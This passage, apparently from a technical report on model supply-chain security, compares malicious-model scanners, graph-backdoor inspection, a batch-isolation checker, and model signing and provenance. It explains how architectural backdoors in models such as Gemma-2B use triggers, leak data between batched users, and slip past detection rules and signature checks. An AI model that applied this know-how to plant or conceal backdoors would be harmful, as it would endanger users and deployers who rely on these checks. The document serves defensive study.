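| Fickling | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2 of 84 | 91 of 252 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

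The last two columns leave out files that the scanner could not process, which makes the results look better than they are. PickleScan's miss rate of 0 per cent, for instance, excludes seven malicious files that it failed to scan. If those count as misses, the rate is at least 7.6 per cent.

The results for ModelScan are fairly consistent, and Kellas and colleagues also counted nine misses. PickleScan's false alarms are harder to reconcile, because it flagged 6.3 per cent of the clean files in one test and 28.7 per cent in the other. Qin and colleagues added 706 clean files, including 21 chosen because Hugging Face had labelled them unsafe, and PickleScan flagged 177 of the 706. In the same test, it also raised roughly 95 false alarms on clean files that Ali and Case had used, where Ali and Case counted only 16. The two teams may have differed on which warnings count as calling a file malicious.

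The results for Fickling conflict even more. Ali and Case report that it missed almost every malicious file and flagged every clean one, which they attribute to files it could not parse. Qin and colleagues found that it caught nearly all the malicious files in a set that largely overlapped with Ali and Case's. In Trail of Bits' own benchmark, Fickling caught 100 per cent of malicious files and passed 99 per cent of clean ones, but the company had created the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean ones.

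The most likely explanation for the false alarms is that the tests used different settings. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist with only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`, while Trail of Bits describes a longer one made for machine learning. The independent results are therefore probably reliable for the default settings but not for the machine-learning mode.

Malicious files are far rarer on a real hub than in these test sets, and most alarms there are false. Ali and Case ran the open-source scanners on 10,000 models from their survey and checked every model that at least one scanner flagged. Of the 565 flagged models, 8 were malicious, or about one in 70, although the scanners wrongly flagged less than 6 per cent of the clean models.

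Qin and colleagues found something similar in Hugging Face's own labels. Among 8,859 pickle files with scan results, Hugging Face had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` for its ordinary purpose.

JFrog reported in March 2025 that more than 96 per cent of the models Hugging Face marked unsafe after pickle scanning were false alarms. It also claimed that its own scanner eliminates 96 per cent of existing false alarms. Both figures come from a vendor, and they measure different things. If 1,000 models were marked unsafe and 960 of them were false alarms, removing 96 per cent of the false alarms would leave about 38, alongside 40 real threats. But JFrog supports its claim with case studies, which cannot show how often its scanner removes a correct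 warning.

Missed files are harder to count, because nobody knows how many malicious models a hub contains. Of the 41 that ModelShield found, ModelScan detected 29 per cent, PickleScan 56 per cent, Fickling 80 per cent and ModelAudit 93 per cent. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the list includes only models it detected. ModelShield caught only 5 of the 8 malicious models found in the 10,000-model check. Flaws in scanners have let malicious files through in practice. One such file stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield flagged it.

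DITTO, a newer tool from Qin and colleagues, tries to reduce false alarms by considering what a function is used for. It traces how a pickle would use each suspicious import, without running the pickle, and uses a language model to classify whether that use looks legitimate. DITTO flagged all of the 92 malicious files and 0.7 per cent of the clean ones. But the result depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DITTO missed 24 malicious files.

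ModelShield classifies a file by what happens when it runs. It raised no false alarms on the 252 clean files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. In 23 of the missed files, the inserted code ran but did nothing harmful, and in 16 of those 23 it only printed text. A scanner that reads the instructions can flag inserted code even if it is harmless. Ali and Case recommend using both methods together.

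## Can inspecting the graph reveal the added branch?

A backdoor built into a model's graph is visible in the model file. An ONNX file lists every operator and connection, so anyone who opens a tampered file can see the operators the attacker added. A backdoor in the weights is much harder to read because it consists of altered values among millions of ordinary numbers.

The hard part of inspecting a graph is telling the attacker's operators from the publisher's. A reviewer can try to do this by looking at a drawing of the graph, comparing it with a trusted copy, applying automatic rules about its shape, or tracing where the input data goes.

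### Looking at a drawing

Netron opens an ONNX file and draws each operator as a box and each connection as a line. The reviewer needs only the file and a rough idea of what the model should look like.

Inspecting the graph works well for a small model. Ring and Divyanshu published drawings of their security-camera model before and after they tampered with it. The original is a single chain from image to answer. In the tampered copy, extra branches leave the input, one for each colour channel, and lead to operators that choose between the model's answer and the attacker's. Even without the first drawing, a reviewer would have reason to ask why such a simple classifier processes the colour channels separately.

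Added branches are harder to find by hand in large models. Even Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, has over 4,000 operators. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into this model. Two of the backdoors together needed 19 more operators, which added 8 kilobytes to the 5.7-gigabyte model. The researchers consider it practically infeasible to find such a small addition by hand.

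Untampered models can also look suspicious. Langford and colleagues show the graph of a clean YOLOv5 object detector and say that its lower part "looks a lot like a backdoor".

Some tools leave out the operators that could reveal an added branch. According to Langford and colleagues, the viewer torchviz draws only the parts of a network that have weights, so a detector without weights does not appear. PyTorch's own printout of a model lists the layers but not the code that connects them. Netron avoids this by reading the stored graph. Langford and colleagues advise checking the graph after the compiler has optimised it, although they admit that optimisation makes a backdoor harder to spot.

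### How well do people do?

Langford and colleagues also tested human reviewers, using Python code rather than drawings. They recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates.

In the first part, the participants did not know the study was about backdoors. They saw two models at a time, had one minute to review each, and chose the one they preferred. In 36 of the 55 choices, one of the two models had a backdoor, and participants picked that model 12 times. They mostly gave familiarity, simplicity and coding style as their reasons. The few who noticed the backdoor's code usually dismissed it as something they didn't understand.

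The study cannot separate the effect of a backdoor from people's opinions of the two designs, because no pair showed the same model with and without its backdoor. The results varied widely between pairs. Four out of five participants preferred a backdoored SwinTransformer to a clean MaxViT, while none of seven preferred a backdoored MobileNetV2 to a clean MNASNet. A third is less than chance, which might be because people disliked the backdoors or because they preferred the designs of the clean models.

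In the second part, the researchers explained what a graph backdoor was and warned that the models might contain one. Participants then had two minutes to examine each model and point out anything suspicious. They viewed backdoored models 30 times and clean ones 25 times.

| Backdoored model | Times viewed | Backdoor identified |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
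| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

These rows add up to 11 out of 30, or 37 per cent, which is the rate in the paper's abstract. The paper's text instead reports 10 out of 55 cases. The 55 includes the 25 viewings of clean models, which had no backdoor to find, so 37 per cent is the better figure. The rate varied widely between models. Eight of the 11 successes came from ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, and participants found the backdoor in only 3 of the 19 viewings of the other four models. In SwinTransformer, they missed it five times out of six even though the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters.

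Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean models. Across the study, they most often suspected standard code that downloads pre-trained weights from a link, followed by code that rescales images using fixed numbers. When they identified a real backdoor, they had little confidence in their answer about half the time.

Langford and colleagues describe these results as anecdotal evidence. The sample was small and came from one department, and talking to an interviewer while working may have influenced the participants. Two minutes is also very little time to read a file that may be hundreds of lines long. An experienced reviewer with a whole day might do much better, but we can't tell from this study how much better. Childress and colleagues cite the 37 per cent figure as the performance of "professional reviewers", but nearly half the participants were undergraduates.

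In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the same six backdoored models to two free chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. GPT-3.5 identified almost none of the backdoors. Bard did better than the human participants overall, although it sometimes refused to answer. Both chatbots also named harmless components. When asked whether anything looked suspicious in a clean ResNet and a clean ViT, GPT-3.5 listed six components in one and nine in the other, and Bard listed five and four. Both systems are long out of date, so the test is weak evidence of what a current language model could find. A useful repeat of the test would count false suspicions as well as backdoors found.

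### Comparing with a reference graph

If the reviewer has a reference graph, a program can match the operators, connections and constants in the two graphs and list any that differ, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether an operator looks strange. If the reference for Gemma-2B were a clean but otherwise identical export, the comparison would narrow more than 4,000 operators down to the 19 that the attacker added and the connections they changed.

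Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an accurate specification of each model's intended architecture for this purpose. They are less clear about which backdoors a comparison can find. They illustrate how it exposes a branch inserted by a compromised compiler, but in a later table they say that inspecting the graph cannot detect such insertions. Both claims can be true, because the branch appears only in graphs made after compilation. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the compiler's output with a reference made by a clean tool.

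They also write that comparison frequently fails when an attacker spreads a backdoor across many layers, but the only work they cite for this is a 2019 paper on detecting poisoned training data. An exact comparison should list every added operator wherever it is, so spreading the backdoor out gives the attacker no obvious advantage.

The comparison is much less useful when the two graphs differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. One export tool may write two operations as separate operators, while another merges them into one. The program would then report many harmless differences, with the attacker's operators among them. Published versions of ResNet18 also differ from each other, so choosing the wrong one as the reference would cause the same problem.

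A developer who has trusted source code can avoid much of this by exporting the model again with the same tool, version and settings as the publisher. That is impossible if the publisher has not released the code. For a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model, the original publisher's graph is a sensible reference, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights but not the graph.

A match with the reference graph rules out an added branch only if the reference is clean. Comparing graphs also doesn't check the weights, so it would miss a backdoor there. And the match applies only to the graph the reviewer compared, which a later compilation step may change.

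### Rules about the graph's shape

Many people who download a model have no reference graph, so security companies offer scanners with general rules about what a backdoor looks like. Protect AI's Guardian scanner has one such rule, PAIT-ONNX-200, which now appears in Palo Alto Networks' threat database. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a graph backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output". Protect AI later added an equivalent rule for TensorFlow models, PAIT-TF-200. JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* describes similar features, including hidden layers, structures that bypass key computations, and paths that run only under certain conditions.

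Such rules need only the file, but ordinary models also have parallel paths, such as ResNet's skip connections. Childress and colleagues note that automated architecture search often produces designs with even more skip connections than people would choose.

Ordinary models also choose between paths. A mixture-of-experts model uses each piece of its input to select which few of its many sub-networks will process that piece. Language models routinely use selection operators to ignore the padding that makes short texts the same length as long ones. In both cases, some values determine which others the model uses, much as in a trigger detector.

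Operators without learned weights are not unusual either. The image-rescaling code that worried participants in the user study applies multiplications and additions with fixed numbers directly to the input. Mish, a function that some networks apply between layers, combines several simpler functions and has no learned weights.

A rule could instead look for the logic inside the detector. Langford and colleagues built theirs from NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Enough of these gates can form any detector, but blocking them may not stop every graph backdoor.

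But an attacker can build the gate in many ways. Langford and colleagues searched for combinations of four operations that behave as a NAND gate and found 1,067 that were exact and 7,709 that were nearly exact. The number grows exponentially as more operations become available. A scanner could block all 1,067 and still miss constructions that use five operations. Blocking the individual operations is no better, because legitimate models use them too.

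Langford and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would ban any sequence of operators without learned weights, except known harmless ones such as Mish. An attacker would then gain little from finding a new way to build a gate. However, the rule would block legitimate models that use a new function until someone added an exception, and they have not measured how often that would happen.

### What does a flag mean?

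According to Palo Alto Networks, a model flagged under the PAIT-ONNX-200 rule "contains an architectural backdoor" and will give unexpected outputs for certain inputs. JFrog says only that a model "may be backdoored".

The results for individual models are also more cautious than the rule's page. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* record two flags from October 2024. Its *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records another for a model in Nvidia's account, scanned on 27 July 2026. All three listings give the rule's title and the result "Suspicious". None identifies a trigger or the part of the graph that set off the rule, so a reader cannot check the finding without analyzing the model independently.

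Childress and colleagues mention a fourth flagged model, SoccerTwos. Pyramids and SoccerTwos are practice games for training software agents, and many learners export models trained on them with the same tool. If that tool produces an unusual but harmless structure, the rule could flag all of these models. This is only a guess from the names, but anyone with several of the files could test it by looking for a shared branch.

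In *security warning on model.onnx*, a Hugging Face user called hugging-joe asked Minish Lab why Protect AI had flagged potion-base-8M, the lab's small text model. Minish Lab called the flag a false positive. It linked to its export code, which it said contained no suspicious branches, and suggested that the model's unconventional design had triggered the detection rule.

Minish Lab has an interest in clearing its own model, but the export code is useful evidence because other people can read it. The code doesn't prove that the uploaded file came from it. Checking this would require running the code and comparing the resulting graph with the published one, using the reference method described above. The discussion ended without such a comparison.

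Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about the flagged models. They first call the models suspicious rather than confirmed, and note that no public analysis had shown the branches could be triggered. Later, they call Protect AI's findings the "first confirmed examples" of backdoors inserted during export, and write that the branches lay dormant until a trigger arrived.

The survey's only source for the stronger claim is the page for PAIT-ONNX-200, which first appeared as Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*. The page explains in general terms how a graph backdoor works, but its current version names no affected model, trigger or compromised export tool. The cautious passage is therefore the one to rely on. The survey's introduction also attributes all 352,000 issues reported from Protect AI's scans to structures resembling graph backdoors, although that total covers every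 kind of threat.

None of this shows that the flagged models are clean. A branch may be malicious even if nobody has found its trigger, which may be very hard to find. For now, a flag under this rule is a reason to examine the model more closely. Palo Alto Networks recommends opening the graph in Netron or contacting the model's creator.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a hub holds 1,000,000 models, of which 100 have graph backdoors. A scanner detects 90 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. These figures are invented, but this would be a good scanner by most standards.

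| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, about 0.9 per cent, are correct. Most are wrong because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help. Even if the scanner caught all 100 backdoors, just under 1 per cent of the models it flagged would contain one. For half the flagged models to contain a backdoor, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one in every 11,000 clean models.

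A second round of human review could help, but only if the reviewers were fairly accurate. Reviewing 10,089 flagged models at two minutes each would take 336 hours. If the reviewers performed like the participants in the user study, they would identify about 33 of the 90 real backdoors and also suspect about 4,000 clean models. These estimates are rough because the study had only 11 participants, but at that level of accuracy, review would not increase the proportion of flags that are correct.

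The same scanner is far more useful when the models are already suspect. If an investigator has 1,000 models from dubious accounts and 100 of them are backdoored, the scanner would flag 90 backdoored models and 9 clean ones, so 91 per cent of its flags would be right.

A buyer therefore needs to know a scanner's false alarm rate on ordinary models. The page for PAIT-ONNX-200 does not give one. Ring and Divyanshu show HiddenLayer's scanner detecting the backdoor in their camera model, but they don't report how many clean models it flags.

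### Tracing the data

Langford and colleagues propose searching much less of the graph. A detector that survives retraining usually reads the raw input, the final output or a frozen part of the model. The reviewer can therefore start at each of these places and check every operator between it and the layers that training will change.

In an untampered ResNet, the image goes straight into one convolution. If a second connection carries the image somewhere else, the reviewer can examine that short path instead of the whole graph. Reviewers also need to check the output side. The GoogLeNet backdoor in the user study read only the model's output scores, so a reviewer who checked only the input side would have missed it.

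Tracing narrows the search, but somebody still has to judge the results. For example, code that rescales an image is harmless, but it also reads the raw input and has no learned weights.

The method also assumes that the user will retrain the model. Many people run a model as they downloaded it, in which case the attacker knows the final weights and can work out what the values in the middle of the network mean. The detector that Küchler and colleagues put in Gemma-2B reads values inside the first attention layer, after learned weights have processed the prompt, so a search that stopped at the first learned layer would miss it. Retraining could change those values enough to break the detector, so the method is more reliable for users who retrain the whole model than for those who leave it unchanged.

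### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues trace data for a different purpose, and their method can prove that one kind of graph backdoor is absent. That kind of backdoor affects servers that process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. Each answer should depend only on the request it responds to. Earlier research found that some mixture-of-experts models break this rule by accident.

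Küchler and colleagues built backdoors that break the separation between users in a batch. The attacker sends a request containing the trigger, and the server processes it together with another user's request. In one version, the attacker receives the other user's answer, and in another, the other user receives the attacker's. Both work every time the trigger fires, because the backdoor copies values from one user's part of the batch to the other's.

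A third version pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour, such as repeating the user's question in its reply. It is less predictable, but with the best settings for each of three language models, it made them repeat the question in 93 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the untampered models. An attacker cannot choose who shares the batch, so targeting a particular person would be difficult, though spying on whoever happened to be in it would be easier.

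Their defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, analyses the ONNX graph before anyone deploys the model:

1. It gives each user's part of the input a numbered label. The weights get a neutral label, because they are the same for everyone.
2. It follows the labels through the graph. Each type of operator has a rule that determines the labels on its output. If an operator adds a value from user 1 to a value from user 2, the result depends on both. An operator that only rearranges values moves their labels with them.
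3. It checks that each user's answer carries that user's label and no other.

Recording every combination of labels would take too much memory for a large batch, so the checker keeps only the smallest and largest label for each value. Leaving aside an extra mark for random values, it combines two values by the rule

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 3 has the labels (3, 3). Combining it with a weight, which has the neutral labels (+∞, −∞), still gives (3, 3). If an operator then brings in a value from user 7, the result is (3, 7), and the different labels show that more than one user has influenced it. The pair does not record whether user 5 also contributed, but detecting the mixing doesn't require that information. Later combinations can only lower the smallest label or raise the largest, so a mixed value can never be mistaken for one user's data.

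The checker can detect the leak without being given the trigger, because its labels follow every route the data could take. Where a backdoor chooses between two users' answers, the result gets both users' labels, even if the trigger never appears. An ordinary test would reveal the leak only if somebody happened to send an input containing the trigger.

If every answer has the right label, nothing in one user's request can change another user's answer. The proof assumes that the server handles batches correctly and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. It does not cover indirect leaks, such as differences in how long a request takes.

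The label check also misses a backdoor that changes only the answer to the input containing the trigger. In the classifier that answers "goldfish", the model's own scores and the detector's number both come from the same user's photograph, and the attacker's scores are constants, so the answer carries one label and the model passes. A stricter labelling rule would not solve this. The checker can treat any mixture of users' data as a fault because an untampered model should never mix them. But every classifier's answer is supposed to depend on the photograph, and the labels cannot distinguish that legitimate dependence from the dependence the attacker added.

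### What the checker found in public models

In May 2025, Küchler and colleagues collected 1,680 model files from 519 repositories of the ONNX Community on Hugging Face. The checker took less than 30 minutes for even the most complex model it analysed.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proven to keep users separate | 361 | 21.5% |
| Leak between users | 269 | 16.0% |
| Neither result | 1,050 | 62.5% |

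The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. The checker could only give a result for a valid ONNX model that used batches, had all array sizes in its graph fixed in advance, and contained only operators the checker had rules for. A file without a result was not checked, so it may or may not leak.

Childress and colleagues correctly report 269 leaking models, but do so in a passage on backdoors inserted by compilers. Küchler and colleagues describe the leaks as unintended and trace them to a standard operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear. This operator saves memory by rounding each number to one of 256 levels. It sets the levels using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data can affect how another's is rounded.

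Suppose one user's values range from 0 to 1 and include 0.2. If these values are processed alone, the levels are 1/255 apart, and 0.2 is exactly one of them. If another user in the batch has a value of 255, the levels are 1 apart, and 0.2 becomes 0. The second user has changed the first user's calculation without either of them knowing. Küchler and colleagues think an attacker might find this hard to exploit, but it breaches the separation that users expect.

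The researchers did not measure how often the checker catches deliberate backdoors, because it detects their own attacks by design. That argument is sound if the rule for each operator is correct, and others can check the rules in the published code.

Each of the 361 proofs applies to a single set of input sizes. An attacker could design a backdoor that works only at some other size, for example with a longer prompt or a larger batch. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise anyone deploying a model to run the checker on every version they intend to use.

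## What do hashes, signatures and build records prove?

Hashes and signatures let a user check whether a file is the same one that a particular publisher released, without searching it for signs of a backdoor as scanners and graph inspection do. If an attacker adds a branch to a published model, the file changes, and the user can detect the change without finding the branch or knowing what a backdoor looks like. But the check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher signed it.

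### Hashing a model made of many files

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash.

Even a tiny edit to a file changes its hash. The backdoors that Küchler and colleagues put in Gemma-2B are hard to find by hand, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would show that it had changed.

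Most models consist of several files, so the publisher needs a way to cover them all. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends a manifest, which is a list of the files with a hash for each. For an image classifier, the manifest might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| model.onnx | 3fa1…9c |
| model.onnx.data | b270…e4 |
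| labels.json | 71d8…05 |

The publisher then signs the manifest once. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that hashing each file separately saves time, because a computer can hash several files in parallel and a user can check only the files they need. Publishers can also split very large files into parts and hash each part. A hash of the manifest itself, called a root hash, identifies the whole model in other documents.

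Signing each file separately would give less protection. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could deliberately combine the graph from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid.

If a hash is published on the same page as the model, anyone who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A signature prevents this by tying the manifest to a key or account that the attacker doesn't control.

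### Signing and verifying

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool for signing models of any format and size. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and the project's leaders work at Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer, the company behind the ShadowLogic demonstrations. By default, the tool uses Sigstore, a public service for signing software:

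1. The tool hashes the model's files and writes the manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated process can use an identity of its own, such as a particular workflow on GitHub.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new signing key. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the key, which the publisher won't need again.
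5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can alter or remove earlier entries without detection.
6. The tool saves the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry in a small file, which the publisher distributes with the model.

To verify the model, the user gives the tool the model's files, the signature file, the account they expect the signature to come from, and that account's login provider. The tool checks that the certificate belongs to this account, that the signature is valid for the manifest, and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

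In a Red Hat demonstration with a small IBM language model, the signed copy passed verification. It failed after the demonstrator deleted one settings file, even though the weights were unchanged.

With the short-lived certificate, a publisher doesn't have to keep one key secret for years, as older systems often required. CoSAI warns that an attacker who obtains a long-lived key can sign malicious models with it. The OpenSSF tool still supports long-lived keys and ordinary certificates, but signatures made with them don't have to appear in Sigstore's log.

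A rogue insider with access to a company's signing account could still produce a valid signature, and the log would only make it visible. Somebody at the company would have to notice the entry, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells publishers to monitor the log for their own identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes too far in claiming that the log stops such an insider from releasing models in the company's name.

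### A file changed after signing

Suppose an honest publisher signs a manifest containing the hash of an image classifier, `model.onnx`. Someone later breaks into the hub and adds a branch that makes the model answer "goldfish" whenever a trigger appears. Verification fails because the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also edits the manifest, verification still fails because the publisher's signature no longer matches it. Verification therefore detects the change whatever the trigger is and however well the branch is hidden.

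Meiklejohn and colleagues made the case for signing models at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They say that real attackers have already exploited weaknesses in the supply chain for open models. In their slides, they describe signing as "a first step" that provides "a basic notion of integrity".

Without signatures, a dishonest hub could silently replace a model for everyone, or send a tampered copy to one chosen user and the original to everyone else, so that other people's checks would find nothing wrong. With signatures, the attacker also needs a valid signature from the publisher's account. If the publisher uses Sigstore, obtaining that signature leaves a lasting public record.

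Signing also makes publishers accountable. If a signed model contains a backdoor, the publisher can't easily blame the hub for adding it. CoSAI expects users to respond by trusting that publisher less. The risk of losing trust deters a company with a reputation to protect much more than someone who has just opened an account.

CoSAI goes further and writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who verify every download and refuse any model that fails. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, therefore argues that a missing signature must stop the model from loading, just as an invalid one would.

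Kliukovkin describes another way around the check, in which an attacker who can't forge a signature substitutes an older version that the publisher signed, or a different model from the same publisher. Both have valid signatures from the expected account. If the publisher had once released a tampered model by mistake and then corrected it, the attacker could bring the tampered version back. To prevent this, the user has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer. Kliukovkin lists proving that a version is the latest one as an open problem.

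### A backdoor already there at signing

If the backdoor branch is in the graph before the publisher signs, the manifest contains the hash of the tampered file. Verification then succeeds for every user, because each has exactly the file the publisher signed.

The publisher may be dishonest, or may be a victim who doesn't know about the branch. In its announcement of the OpenSSF tool, Google (2025) names architectural backdoors as one way to tamper with a model. It says that signing a model during training and verifying it before every use would let each user trust it, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". For a graph backdoor, that assumption must also cover the architecture code and the export tool.

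A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing later, just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. A model with a branch added during any of those steps would still receive a valid Nvidia signature.

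An early signature doesn't cover later steps. Exporting a trained PyTorch model to ONNX produces a new file with a new hash, so the signature on the PyTorch file can't be used to verify it. The publisher has to sign again after each step. If investigators later find a backdoor, they can compare the signed versions to work out which step introduced it.

### An attacker's own signature

Anyone with a suitable account can sign a model. The driver in the earlier licence-plate example could sign the backdoored model with an ordinary GitHub account. If the road's operator then verified the signature against that account, the check would succeed.

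The signature proves that someone who could log in to the account signed the model. It doesn't prove who that person is or whether they are honest. Users therefore have to decide whom to trust before they verify anything, and CoSAI's procedure starts with this decision.

Signing is more useful against impersonation. An attacker who uploads a model under a name that resembles Meta's can't sign it with Meta's account, so a user who checks for the real account would reject the model. If the attacker had stolen the login for that account, the user would accept the model, at least until Meta noticed the unexpected entry in the log.

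A user who doesn't specify an expected signer loses this protection. Suppose the attacker replaces the classifier with the goldfish version, deletes the publisher's signature and adds their own. A check that accepts any valid signature would pass the replacement. The check would prove only that the files haven't changed since somebody signed them.

The OpenSSF tool guards against this mistake by requiring the user to enter an identity. According to Sigstore's documentation, this setting has no sensible defaults. But the user still has to find the right identity, and if they copy it from the model's own page, an attacker who controls the page could put a different account there. The publisher's official website or a list that the user's organisation maintains would be a safer source.

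The same caution applies to a "signed" badge on a hub. The badge shows that a signature exists and, if the hub has checked it, that it is valid, but the user still needs to know whose signature it is.

### Files left outside the signature

ONNX lets developers store a model's weights in a separate file, which they do with large models. The main file then contains the graph and the location of each block of weights. The ONNX specification includes an optional field for a checksum of the external file. If a publisher signs only `model.onnx` and leaves this field empty, an attacker can replace the weights without invalidating the signature.

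If a model comes as a safetensors file with Python architecture code, and the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker could add a graph backdoor to the code without affecting the signature.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses a model's unsigned templates and settings. According to the paper, developers commonly sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights, and often edit the templates and settings afterwards. The paper says that signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, would prevent the attack.

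*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that covers weights, settings, tokenizers and other related files as one unit. If the publisher signs the entire folder, replacing the external weights or the architecture code makes verification fail. A user who downloads a signed model therefore needs to check that the manifest includes every file the model will load.

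### Converted and compressed copies

Many people run quantized copies of language models, which store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. GGUF, a popular format for these copies, holds the weights and settings, while the program that runs the model supplies the graph. The main concern is therefore a backdoor in the weights.

Converting a model produces a different file, so the original developer's signature can't verify the copy. The person who converted the model could sign the new file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that this signature shows only who made the copy, and that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored one. To link the copy to the original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same file, bit for bit.

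Such checks can work at scale for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that over 96 per cent of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, passed tests in which a computer built each package twice under different conditions and compared the results.

They then looked at 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything their procedure required. The original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148, but no repository fully described the computer setup used to make the copy. Only 19 model cards (the models' documentation pages) gave the version of the conversion program. GGUF has no field for these details.

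The score of zero measures missing records, and many of the conversions may still be repeatable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that had published their inputs. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

The first detail was the exact number format for each group of weights. The second was a compiler setting that controls how the computer rounds a calculation of the form a·b + c. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits, a and b are both 1.1, and c is 0.045. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.2, and adding 0.045 gives 1.245, which rounds to 1.2. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.255, which rounds to 1.3. Real computers keep far more digits, but the difference is sometimes enough to change the stored weights.

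Some conversions also use calibration statistics, which estimate how much each weight matters. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text the converter had used. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. The converter therefore has to publish the original statistics and include their hash in a signed record.

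Small mismatches are hard to interpret because an honest copy and a tampered one can both fail to match. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate the two. Their method could detect changes spread evenly across the weights if there were enough of them, but it missed a targeted change. An exact match is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that the conversion was faithful. If the original contains a backdoor, an honest conversion may carry the backdoor into the new file, and repeating the conversion will produce the same file each time.

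### What provenance records add

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the publisher made the model. A provenance record is a signed account of who produced a model file, how, and from what. In ordinary software, many such records follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). As *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains, a SLSA record gives the build system's identity, instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. Sigstore's developers have a separate project for producing SLSA records for models.

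Suppose a publisher uses an automated build service to export the goldfish classifier to ONNX. The service signs a build record that lists the hashes of the source code, the weights, the export tool and the finished file.

If someone adds the branch by hand after export, the finished file's hash no longer matches the record. If the branch is in the source code, a reviewer can use the record to find exactly which code to read, provided the code is public. If a compromised export tool added the branch, the record identifies the tool but doesn't show that it was compromised. If the attacker controls the build service, the service could sign a false record.

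An AI bill of materials is a list of a model's components, such as datasets, software libraries and other models. SPDX and CycloneDX are two formats for such lists. The lists are most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a base model turns out to contain a backdoor, a company can search its lists for every product that depends on that model. But a list contains only what its author enters, and an attacker is unlikely to list a backdoor.

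*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a bill of materials shows what is in a file and Sigstore's log shows who signed it, but neither shows which hub delivered it. This matters little for detecting a graph backdoor, because two files with the same hash contain the same graph wherever they came from.

Lineage is the chain from a base model to the models made from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research which found that these links are often implicit and poorly tracked. Each round of fine-tuning produces new weights, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that publishers then have to sign again. Some developers also distribute adapters, small sets of extra weights that users combine with a base model when they run it. Users then need to verify both the adapter and the base model.

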